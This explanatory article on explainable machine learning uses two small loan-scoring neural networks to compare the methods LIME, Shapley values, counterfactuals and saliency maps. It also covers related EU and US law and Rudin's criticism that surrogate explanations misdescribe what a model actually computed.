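# Explainable machine learning and the criticism that explanations leave out how systems actually run

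## What happens when a neural network runs, and what it could mean to explain it

Explainable machine learning is a field of research that tries to explain why a machine learning system produced a given output. A machine learning system is a program whose behaviour comes largely from data. Engineers choose a general form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure sets those numbers from examples. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants and hospitals use them to estimate the risk of disease, and the people affected often ask for the reason behind a result. Deep neural networks, the type behind most current AI, have millions or billions of these adjustable numbers, and nobody wrote down a rule that could serve as the reason.

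Researchers have developed methods for explaining a network's outputs, many of which fit a second, simpler model to those outputs and offer it as the explanation. Critics object that the simpler model need not match what the network did when it ran, and some conclude that only an analysis of the network's own calculation can explain the network. Others reply that every useful explanation leaves things out, including an analysis of the calculation. Judging between these views requires some idea of what a network's calculation consists of, and a very small network is enough to show most of it.

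### Units, weights and layers

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers. In between are *units*, also called "neurons" after the nerve cells that inspired the first designs, though they only do arithmetic. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products (usually together with a constant), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A large weight makes a number count for a lot in the sum, and a negative weight makes it count against the sum.

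A common choice for the fixed function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* lists both ReLU and the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Units are arranged in *layers*. Another textbook chapter, *Feedforward Neural Networks*, defines a layer as a function that turns one list of numbers into another, and a network as a chain of such functions, f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))). The last function is the output layer and the earlier ones are hidden layers. The number of functions, n, is the network's depth, which is where the "deep" in "deep learning" comes from. Every connection between one layer and the next has its own weight.

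### Two small networks that always agree

Suppose a lender refuses any applicant whose score is above 2, and a network computes the score from two figures: the number of missed payments (x1) and the debt in tens of thousands of dollars (x2). Neither figure can be negative. Network A has two hidden units and adds them together:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2), score = h1 + h2

Network B has the same shape and different weights:

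g1 = ReLU(x2 − x1), g2 = ReLU(x1), score = g1 + g2

Both networks always return the larger of the two inputs. In A, if missed payments are the larger input, h1 holds the difference, and adding the debt back gives x1. Otherwise, h1 is zero and the output is the debt. B does the same with the inputs swapped. With either network, the lender refuses anyone with more than two missed payments or a debt above 20,000 dollars.

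Take an applicant with three missed payments and a debt of 10,000 dollars, which enters the network as 1.

| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | x1 = 3, x2 = 1 | x1 = 3, x2 = 1 |
| Weighted sums | 3 − 1 = 2, and 1 | 1 − 3 = −2, and 3 |
| After ReLU | h1 = 2, h2 = 1 | g1 = 0, g2 = 3 |
| Score | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Decision | refusal | refusal |

The two networks produce the same outputs through different calculations, and the difference shows up if someone interferes with them. Setting A's first hidden unit to zero lowers its score for this applicant to 1, which means a loan. Setting B's first hidden unit, g1, to zero changes nothing because it was already zero. The outputs also agree only when the inputs stay in their proper range. With inputs of 3 and −1, A returns 4 and B returns 3.

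Philosophers call this situation multiple realisability. As Greif describes it in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, one complex operation can break down into various sets of distinct elements that jointly perform the same function. Knowing the operation is therefore not enough to tell which elements carried it out.

Without ReLU, neither network could pick out the larger number. A's score would be (x1 − x2) + x2, which equals x1 regardless of the debt, and B's would always be x2. The course notes *Neural Networks* state that any number of layers with no such function between them are equivalent to a single linear step. ReLU divides the possible inputs into regions, each with a different linear rule. A and B have two regions, one where missed payments are larger and one where debt is larger, while large networks have a great many.

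The weights of a real network are set by *training* rather than by hand. In the usual procedure, the weights start out random. The computer runs the network on an example with a known right answer, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with further examples, often millions of them. The error depends only on the output. If the lender's files always gave the larger figure as the right score, A and B would both have zero error, so the error would not move training from one towards the other. The final weights depend partly on the random start and the order of the examples.

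### The forward pass and its record

Each column of the table shows a *forward pass*, the layer-by-layer calculation of a network's output from an input. Each column is also nearly an *execution trace*, a record of every value computed in one run, but it leaves out the multiplications by 0, 1 and −1. Including those, network A performs eleven operations per applicant (six multiplications, three additions and two uses of ReLU), which a person can check in under a minute.

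No person could read the same kind of record for a network of practical size. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify a single picture. Reading that trace at one operation per second, without stopping, would take more than three hundred years. ResNet is small compared with today's language models, which have many billions of weights and run a new forward pass for each fragment of a word they add to an answer. A model that uses ten billion weights per fragment performs at least ten billion multiplications each time, so an answer of a thousand fragments takes at least ten trillion.

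Besides being long, a trained network's trace can be hard to interpret. Every number in the toy trace has an obvious meaning because a person chose the inputs and wrote the formulas. For example, h1 is the amount by which missed payments exceed debt. A trained network's weights come from an optimisation procedure, and its trace might record that a unit in the fortieth layer held 0.83 without indicating what 0.83 measured.

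### Explaining the processing and explaining the representation

Explaining a network can therefore mean at least two things. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish explaining a network's *processing*, or why a particular input led to a particular output, from explaining its *representation*, or what information the network contains. They compare the first to explaining a program's execution trace and the second to explaining the program's internal data structures.

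The loan example has an answer of each type, and the answers differ between the two networks. In B's processing, the three missed payments pass through g2 unchanged and the other unit contributes nothing. In A's, debt supplies one of the three points, and the amount by which missed payments exceed debt supplies the other two. Someone who saw only inputs and scores could not tell which account was right, even after trying every possible applicant.

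A's hidden layer represents both of the applicant's figures, since h2 is the debt and h1 + h2 is the number of missed payments. The debt can't be recovered from B's hidden layer, which would hold the same values, 0 and 3, for anyone with three missed payments and a debt between zero and 30,000 dollars. An investigator looking for the debt figure would therefore find it in A but not in B, even though the two networks produce the same output for any given applicant.

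Representations in a large network are more practical to study than individual operations, because the network has far fewer layers and channels than operations. Gilpin and colleagues point out that ResNet's billions of operations fall into about 100 layers, each of which computes between 64 and 2,048 channels of information per pixel. Researchers can study a whole layer, a single unit, or a direction that mixes several units in fixed proportions.

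The same paper proposes judging an explanation by how easily a person can understand it and by how complete it is. A more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. For a self-contained program such as a neural network, one can always give a perfectly complete explanation by publishing all the parameters and mathematical operations. For network A, this would take two lines and would satisfy most people. Part of the wider dispute is whether it would explain anything for ResNet.

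### What can be opaque, and to whom

People often call neural networks opaque. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or state may keep a system secret, most people may lack the training to read its code, or the difficulty may lie in machine learning itself, because optimisation over a huge number of dimensions does not fit the scale and style of human reasoning. The first two can affect even a toy like network A, since a lender could hide it from applicants and many applicants could not read its formulas. The third comes with size and complexity, and it remains when an expert has full access. It also makes opacity depend partly on the observer. Greif cites the most widely used definition, by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its relevant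 elements.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and asks what skilled users and builders can fail to know about their own systems. She divides the knowledge they might want into three forms.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a system turns an input into an output. Creel gives climate models as an example of systems that lack it. Scientists build these models up over time by joining sub-models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and programmers add "kludges", local fixes that make the whole model run but have no basis in theory. The model may still appear to follow a tidy algorithm even though the kludges have changed that algorithm. Machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the training, which engineers generally know very well,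 and the one that training produces.

*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. An algorithm can be implemented in many ways, and any implementation can contain mistakes. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors, including numerical integration errors that cosmologists had not known about.

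*Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel describes telescopes hung from balloons high in the atmosphere, where cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip stored bits between 0 and 1. The result is wrong even though the algorithm and code are right, and only knowledge of that run on that machine reveals why. The loan network could fail in the same way. A computer stores the number 3 as 11 in binary, and one flipped bit turns it into 01, which is 1. The applicant with three missed payments would then score 1 and get the loan.

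Run transparency requires more than an execution trace. Creel's other example is the scores that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will offend again. These scores often use the number of prior arrests, which is biased where police arrest one racial group more readily than another for the same conduct. A trace would accurately record the number of arrests but not how it arose.

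According to Creel, each of the three forms can occur without the others, and neural networks are a good example. An engineer who has the weights and an input image can calculate the response of every unit in a small network, and in that sense knows how the code does its job. The engineer may still not know what algorithm the network has learned, and Creel thinks tracing alone will not reveal it.

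### Marr's levels

Creel took the idea partly from the vision researcher David Marr, who argued that an information-processing device has to be understood at three levels. Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, explains them with a cash register. The top level, the *computational theory*, covers what the device computes and why that is the right thing to compute. A cash register adds because addition fits what people expect from a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor splitting them into two piles changes the total, and returning an item cancels its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The middle level is *representation and algorithm*, for instance Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of carrying digits. The bottom level is *hardware implementation*. A cash register built from transistors may follow the same algorithm as a child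 with a pencil, on very different hardware.

At the top level, the two loan networks are identical. Both compute the larger of two numbers, because the lender wants either warning sign to be enough for a refusal. They differ at the middle level, where A starts with the debt and adds any amount by which missed payments exceed it, while B starts with the missed payments and adds any amount by which the debt exceeds them. At the bottom level they need not differ, since both could run on the same laptop.

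Creel compares functional transparency to Marr's middle level, the algorithm, and run transparency to his bottom level, the hardware. Neither Marr's top level, which covers what a system computes and why, nor Creel's structural transparency has a counterpart in the other scheme. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), comes closer to her scheme because it lists four levels. The extra level, between algorithm and hardware, is where an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms, which roughly matches the place of code in structural transparency.

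Marr regarded the levels as only loosely coupled, so that some facts need an explanation at one level and some at another. The physical machinery of the eye explains the afterimage left by a light bulb. Explaining why a drawing of a cube seems to flip between two orientations takes more than an account of nerve cells, which would leave out the fact that the drawing has two plausible readings in three dimensions. Marr gave the top level priority, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Much of the later argument over neural networks is about whether the top level should also have priority for machines that nobody designed at that level.

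### Explainability and interpretability

Writers in this field use "interpretability" and "explainability" inconsistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions. Some writers put interpretability first and hold that a model with transparent workings explains its outputs by default. Others hold the reverse, that an explainable model is always interpretable but an interpretable one may fail to give valid explanations. Gilpin and colleagues hold a similar view. Many writers treat the words as synonyms. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes a loose distinction and then uses the two interchangeably, which it reports is common practice.

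Official guidance has not settled how explainability differs from interpretability. NIST (2021), the US government's standards agency, argued from experimental psychology that they are distinct requirements. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, explainability concerns a system's mechanisms, or how it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns what the output means to a user, or why. Many researchers use the terms in nearly the opposite way. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which is hostile to the field, alleges that the vagueness helps some of the field's defenders stay "strategically flexible" under criticism. The confusion also seems ordinary among people who work on language technology. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants thought the terms interchangeable, though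 10 agreed that interpretability refers to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings.

In the majority usage in those interviews, which is the more convenient one, *explainability* is the goal of giving people a usable account of why a system produced its output. *Interpretability* means understanding how the model itself works, and *mechanistic interpretability* is research that seeks this understanding by finding the internal parts and interactions that cause a network's behaviour. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) draws a similar distinction without relying on either word. It separates transparency, which concerns the question "how does the model work?", from post hoc explanation, which concerns "what else can the model tell me?" and is produced by a separate procedure after training, without changing the model. Lipton added that the division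 is not absolute, since some post hoc techniques try to uncover what a model's parameters do.

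## The demand for explanations and the methods built to meet it

Most of the demand for explanations comes from people who must act on a system's output or live with its consequences. Lawmakers have turned part of that demand into legal rights, and researchers have developed methods to meet it. Most of these methods are post hoc in Lipton's sense and do not change the trained model.

### Why people want reasons

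Suppose the lender's applicant, whose record shows three missed payments and a debt of 10,000 dollars, knows that one payment arrived on time and the bank misfiled it. With the count corrected to two, her score would be 2 and she would get the loan. She can make that case only if she learns that missed payments led to the rejection. If the lender tells her nothing, she may spend months paying off a debt that had no effect on the result.

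BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of more than 40 European consumer groups, applies similar reasoning to insurance, jobs and housing. BEUC argues that a right to complain is of little use to people who can't tell whether anything went wrong. For instance, someone who suspects sex discrimination needs to know which factors entered the decision. BEUC also expects that having to disclose their criteria will deter companies from using unfair ones.

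A doctor needs to know a system's reasons to judge when to overrule it. If a program that is right about 95 scans in 100 disagrees with her about a scan, she can't tell from its accuracy whether this is one of the five it gets wrong, but she might if she knew what it relied on. In the 1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of them, a set of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The team also had a neural network that predicted deaths more accurately, but decided against using it on patients because nobody could tell whether it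 had learned the same pattern or a more dangerous one.

Developers want to catch such errors before anyone relies on the system. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, argue that developers need to check whether high accuracy comes from a sound representation of the problem or from artefacts in the data. Ordinary testing often misses artefacts because the test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same artefacts. One image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright notice that appeared on many horse pictures in a standard collection, and it did well in tests because the test pictures carried the notice too.

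Scientists often want to understand a phenomenon as well as predict it. A chemist may have a model that reliably predicts which molecules cause genetic mutations. If she knew which part of a molecule the model responds to, she might be able to guess how the mutations happen and test that guess in the laboratory. Montavon and colleagues cite studies in physics, chemistry and biology in which researchers gained new insights of this kind by combining interpretation techniques with deep networks.

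Supporters of explainability want an account in terms that its reader already understands, not a list of ten billion multiplications. They don't think anyone should have to give up an accurate model to get such an account. Montavon and colleagues regard post hoc techniques as a challenge to the belief, once held by many researchers, that simple models are always easier to interpret than complex ones.

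### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and cases that EU or national law authorises. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

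Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and isn't binding. The Court of Justice settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that Article 15(1)(h) provides "a genuine right to an explanation".

The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her by computer as not creditworthy. (In an earlier case about the German company SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.) The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its rating, and the company replied that it didn't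 have to disclose more because of its trade secrets. Yet the score it sent CK suggested very good credit standing, and it stated that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

An Austrian court asked an expert what information CK should receive. The expert listed the data about her that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said she should receive a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

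The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. But a company can't use the complexity of its system as a reason not to explain it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. They also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the good score it sent to CK and the profile that led to the refusal.

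A company that invokes trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Austrian law generally denied access where a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR.

The judgment gives some support to both sides of the wider dispute. The words "actually applied" seem to require a true account of what happened to the data, rather than a merely plausible one. But even an accurate execution trace would fail the Court's test, because it describes every step in detail. The judges didn't consider whether an account drawn from a second, simpler model describes the procedure actually applied. They didn't need to, because Dun & Bradstreet appears to have used a formula with a value for each factor, which a company can summarise directly.

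### The AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers many in which a person makes the final choice. *Article 86*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for an explanation when a company or public body takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They are then entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

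Article 86 covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those that help to run critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for credit scoring, recruitment, university admission, welfare benefits and asylum. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which BEUC takes to mean that the GDPR comes first where both could apply. BEUC also argues that courts should read Article 86 in light of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, because the Act and the GDPR use similar words for similar purposes.

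It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a guide by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Act as a whole kept its August starting date, but the rules that classify and regulate the systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. The preamble to the amendment, on EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

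The amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that the postponement doesn't cover Article 86 itself, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the right depends on a category of systems whose defining rules don't apply yet, and Article 113, which sets the dates, doesn't resolve this mismatch. People may be unable to rely on the right before December 2027. Even after that, the Act will generally not cover a scoring system that was on the market before then unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

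### Adverse action notices in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give notice of the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary suggests giving no more than about four reasons, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant. "Number of missed payments" would therefore be enough for the applicant at (3, 1). A typical reason on a real notice is that card balances are too high compared to credit limits.

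Lenders may choose how to pick the reasons. One method in the commentary is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. This is easy with a traditional scorecard, where each factor earns its own points and the score is their total. It is harder with the loan network, whose score is the larger of two figures, and harder still with a network of a million weights. A lender that uses such a model needs a way to divide the score among the inputs, and several of the methods below do this.

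### DARPA's research programme

From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which helped make "XAI" the usual name of the field. The programme was meant to help military staff who would have to work with AI systems, such as an analyst deciding whether to pass on a computer's warning or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. DARPA wanted models that were easier to understand, with little or no loss of accuracy, and it wanted users to understand the systems well enough to trust them to the right degree.

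The planners expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because deep networks, the most accurate models at the time, were also the hardest to explain. Some of the eleven research teams tried to make the features of deep networks easier to explain by changing how the networks learn. Others worked on models with a readable structure from the start. A third strategy was to treat any model as a black box and infer a simpler, explainable model from its behaviour.

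The teams tested their systems on more than 12,000 people. When the programme ended, its managers reported that users preferred systems that came with explanations, and that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong. The task also had to be hard enough for an explanation to be worth reading, and the effort of reading it could make people perform worse. In some projects, training a system to produce explanations as well as answers improved its answers, contrary to the expected trade-off. The managers concluded that there was no universal solution because different users and tasks need different explanations.

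### LIME

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in 2016. It relies on the idea that a complicated function may look simple near a single input, as a bend in a road looks straight over a few metres. LIME fits a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the original's outputs and that people read instead. For the applicant at (3, 1), the steps are as follows.

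1. Invent many similar applicants by changing her figures slightly, for example (2.8, 1.1), (3.3, 0.7) and (3.1, 1.4).
2. Run the network on each of them. For these three it returns 2.8, 3.3 and 3.1.
3. Give the invented applicants more weight the closer they are to the real one.
4. Find the formula of the type score = a + b·x1 + c·x2 that has the smallest weighted squared error on these results.
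5. Present b and c as the importance of missed payments and debt.

Each score in the second step equals the number of missed payments, so the formula score = x1 fits perfectly. LIME gives missed payments a weight of 1 and debt a weight of 0. When a model has hundreds of inputs, LIME also limits how many can have nonzero weights, to keep the result short enough to read.

The perfect fit depends on the neighbourhood. The network is exactly linear as long as missed payments exceed debt. If the invented applicants include people whose debt exceeds their missed payments, no linear formula fits them all. If the applicants are spread evenly from zero to four on both inputs and all count equally, the best formula is score = 2/3 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. Both factors now look equally important, and the surrogate gives the applicant a score of about 2.67 instead of 3. The person running LIME has to choose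 the size of the neighbourhood, and for a large network there is no diagram of the regions to guide the choice.

LIME can also explain decisions about pictures and text. It divides a picture into patches, greys out a random selection of them, and repeats this many times to find which patches raise the score. For text, it deletes words instead of greying out patches.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should share a profit when the value of each person's work depends on who else is there. In his solution, the members join one at a time, and each member's share is the amount the profit rises when they join, averaged over every possible order. When the method is applied to a model, the inputs are the team and the model's score is the profit.

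An input that has not joined yet still needs a value, because the network can't run without one. The analyst chooses a *baseline*, a set of stand-in values. If the baseline is (0, 0), meaning an applicant with no missed payments and no debt, the loan network's four relevant scores are 0 for (0, 0), 3 for (3, 0), 1 for (0, 1) and 3 for (3, 1).

| Order of joining | Missed payments add | Debt adds |
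|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Debt first | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Average | (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |

Missed payments receive 2.5 of the three points and debt receives 0.5. Debt gets a share because it would have produced a score of 1 on its own, even though removing it from this applicant's file would not change the score.

For n inputs, the share of input i is the sum, over every set S of the other inputs, of

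|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have their baseline values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets to evaluate, so practical software estimates the Shapley values from a sample or takes shortcuts that work for particular types of model. The best-known package, SHAP, grew out of a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee. They also proved that LIME's fitting procedure returns Shapley values if it switches inputs on and off and weights the cases in a particular way.

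Shapley values are attractive mainly because Shapley proved that no other rule for dividing up a score has all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the difference between the score and the baseline score. Two inputs that always have the same effect get equal shares. An input that never has any effect gets nothing. If a score is the sum of two models' scores, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two models. A lender accused of dividing up the score to suit itself could point to this theorem.

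The theorem doesn't determine the baseline, though. If the lender compares the applicant with someone who has no missed payments and a debt of 20,000 dollars, the baseline is (0, 2) and its score is 2. The same calculation then gives missed payments 1.5 points and debt −0.5. The applicant's debt now counts in her favour because it is smaller than the baseline debt.

### Counterfactual explanations

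Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. A computer finds it by searching for the altered input closest to the real case that gets the desired result. This method deals directly with the decision instead of dividing up a score, as other methods do.

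At (3, 1), lowering missed payments from three to two would lower the score to 2 and reverse the refusal, since the lender refuses only scores above 2. No reduction in debt would help, because even at (3, 0) the score is still 3. The explanation is therefore "with two missed payments, you would have received the loan". It is short, easy to check by running the network again, and reveals nothing about the formula that a company might want to keep secret. It also closely resembles the type of information the Court of Justice suggested might be enough for CK.

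Other applicants are harder to advise. Someone at (3, 3) needs to lower both figures to 2, because lowering either one alone would not change the decision. A search that altered one input at a time would therefore find no explanation. In a model with many inputs, there may be dozens of different changes that would each reverse the decision, and which one is "closest" depends on how the analyst weighs a missed payment against ten thousand dollars. Some changes are also impossible for the applicant to make. She cannot undo a missed payment, for example, though she can dispute a wrong record or wait until an old one drops off her file.

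### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that a network's output is most sensitive to. The simplest kind uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. At (3, 1), raising missed payments from 3 to 3.1 raises the score by 0.1, so the gradient for missed payments is 1. Raising debt from 1 to 1.1 doesn't change the score, so the gradient for debt is 0.

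A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input numbers, and changing them one at a time would mean running the network 150,000 times. Backpropagation, a procedure already used in training, is quicker. In training, it works backwards from the output through the layers to find how much each weight affected the error. It can also continue to the input and produce the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass. Software then squares the gradients or takes their absolute values, and colours each pixel accordingly. Ideally, the map for a picture of a boat highlights the boat's pixels. Such a map may still not match what the network computed, and researchers have tested this in several ways.

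Montavon and colleagues warn that a gradient explains a variation in the output rather than the output itself. For a picture of a car, it shows which pixels, if changed, would make the image look more or less like a car to the network, while a user probably wants to know what makes it a car. One remedy is to multiply each gradient by the input's value. In a ReLU network that adds no constants to its sums, these products always add up to the output. The loan networks are of this type. Missed payments contribute 1 × 3 = 3 and debt contributes 0 × 1 = 0, so the output is 3.

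A related technique, activation maximisation, explains a whole class instead of one decision. It searches for the image that the network rates most likely to be, for instance, a goose, with a penalty for straying too far from plain grey. The results are often mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour, and look unnatural. Adding a second model, which represents what real images look like, makes them more lifelike. But Montavon and colleagues caution against relying too much on it when checking a network for faults, because it can hide them. For example, a network that had learned something odd about geese might still produce a realistic picture of one.

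### Different answers, and the same answer for both networks

The methods disagree about this single applicant, even though the function has only two inputs.

| Method | Missed payments | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, small neighbourhood | 1 | 0 |
| LIME, zero to four on both inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 2) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
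| Gradient times input | 3 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | lower to 2 | no change |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent. LIME's weights and the gradient are rates, in points of score per missed payment, while Shapley values are amounts of score, so a 1 from one method and a 2.5 from another need not conflict. The methods also answer different questions. It is true both that a small change in debt makes no difference to this applicant's score and that debt alone would have given her a score of 1. Still, an applicant who asks whether her debt counted against her could hear that it did, that it didn't, or that it helped, depending on which method the lender used and how it was set up. This gives lenders some room to steer attention away from a particular factor.

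Every answer in the table is the same for networks A and B. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual searches only feed inputs to a network and read the outputs, which are identical for A and B. Backpropagation passes through the layers, but it calculates the slope of the output, which is also the same for both networks at (3, 1). The methods could distinguish A from B only by accident, for instance if LIME generated an applicant with a negative debt, for whom the two networks return different scores.

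Some post hoc methods use a model's internal structure. Relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back layer by layer. The method divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same at every layer. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current flowing through a circuit.

In network A, the score of 3 splits into 2 for h1 and 1 for h2. Missed payments raised h1 and debt lowered it. One common version of the method passes relevance back only to inputs that raised a unit, so missed payments get 2 points through h1 and debt gets 1 through h2. In network B, the whole score passes through g2 to missed payments, so the result is 3 and 0. This version therefore distinguishes the two calculations. If the method also counts inputs that lowered a unit, debt loses one point through h1 and gains one through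 h2, and the result is 3 and 0 for both networks.

Even so, Montavon and colleagues sought a functional understanding of networks, which they contrasted with "a lower-level mechanistic or algorithmic understanding". They wanted to characterise a model's behaviour as a black box, without trying to reveal its inner workings or internal representations. Creel uses "functional" differently. Her functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a system follows, which Montavon and colleagues explicitly set aside.

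## The criticism that an explanation describes something other than the run

Most post hoc methods describe networks A and B in the same way, although the two carry out different calculations. Critics of explainable machine learning consider this a serious failing, because an applicant who asks why a system refused her wants to know what that system did. They disagree about the cause. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects that a second model will differ from the one it imitates. David Berry, a digital humanities scholar, objects to leaving the explanation to another machine when people could read the software themselves. Beatrice Fazi, who writes on the philosophy of computation, doubts that a deep network's abstractions have human equivalents that an explanation could express.

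### Rudin's argument against surrogates

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers decisions such as parole, medical treatment and credit. By an "explanation" she means a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. She argues that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box completely would equal it and make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people it covers. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

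LIME's formula for the loan applicant, score = x1, has this fault. It matches the networks exactly near her own figures. But for someone with one missed payment and a debt of 30,000 dollars, the formula gives a score of 1, which means a loan, while the networks give a score of 3, which means a refusal.

The argument is weaker for a single case than for a whole population. A lender can run both models on one applicant's file and see whether they agree. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) points out that probing is in general the only way to find where a surrogate differs from its original, so the lender can't be sure about future applicants. The argument also doesn't cover counterfactual explanations, which involve no second model. "With two missed payments, you would have received the loan" is true of both networks. Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals,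 for instance that the smallest change may differ from person to person.

Her more serious charge is that a surrogate can agree with a model for different reasons. Network B is a perfect surrogate for network A in that their outputs always agree, but anyone who read B to explain A would conclude that debt contributed nothing, when in A it supplied one of the applicant's three points.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the data her team has used, and that COMPAS does not appear to be linear. A linear approximation could therefore give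 weight to race even if COMPAS never used it. Rudin can't show that COMPAS ignores race, because its formula is secret, but her criticism only requires that it might. Telling a defendant that "the model predicts your arrest because you are black" might summarise the scores accurately but misdescribe how COMPAS calculated them.

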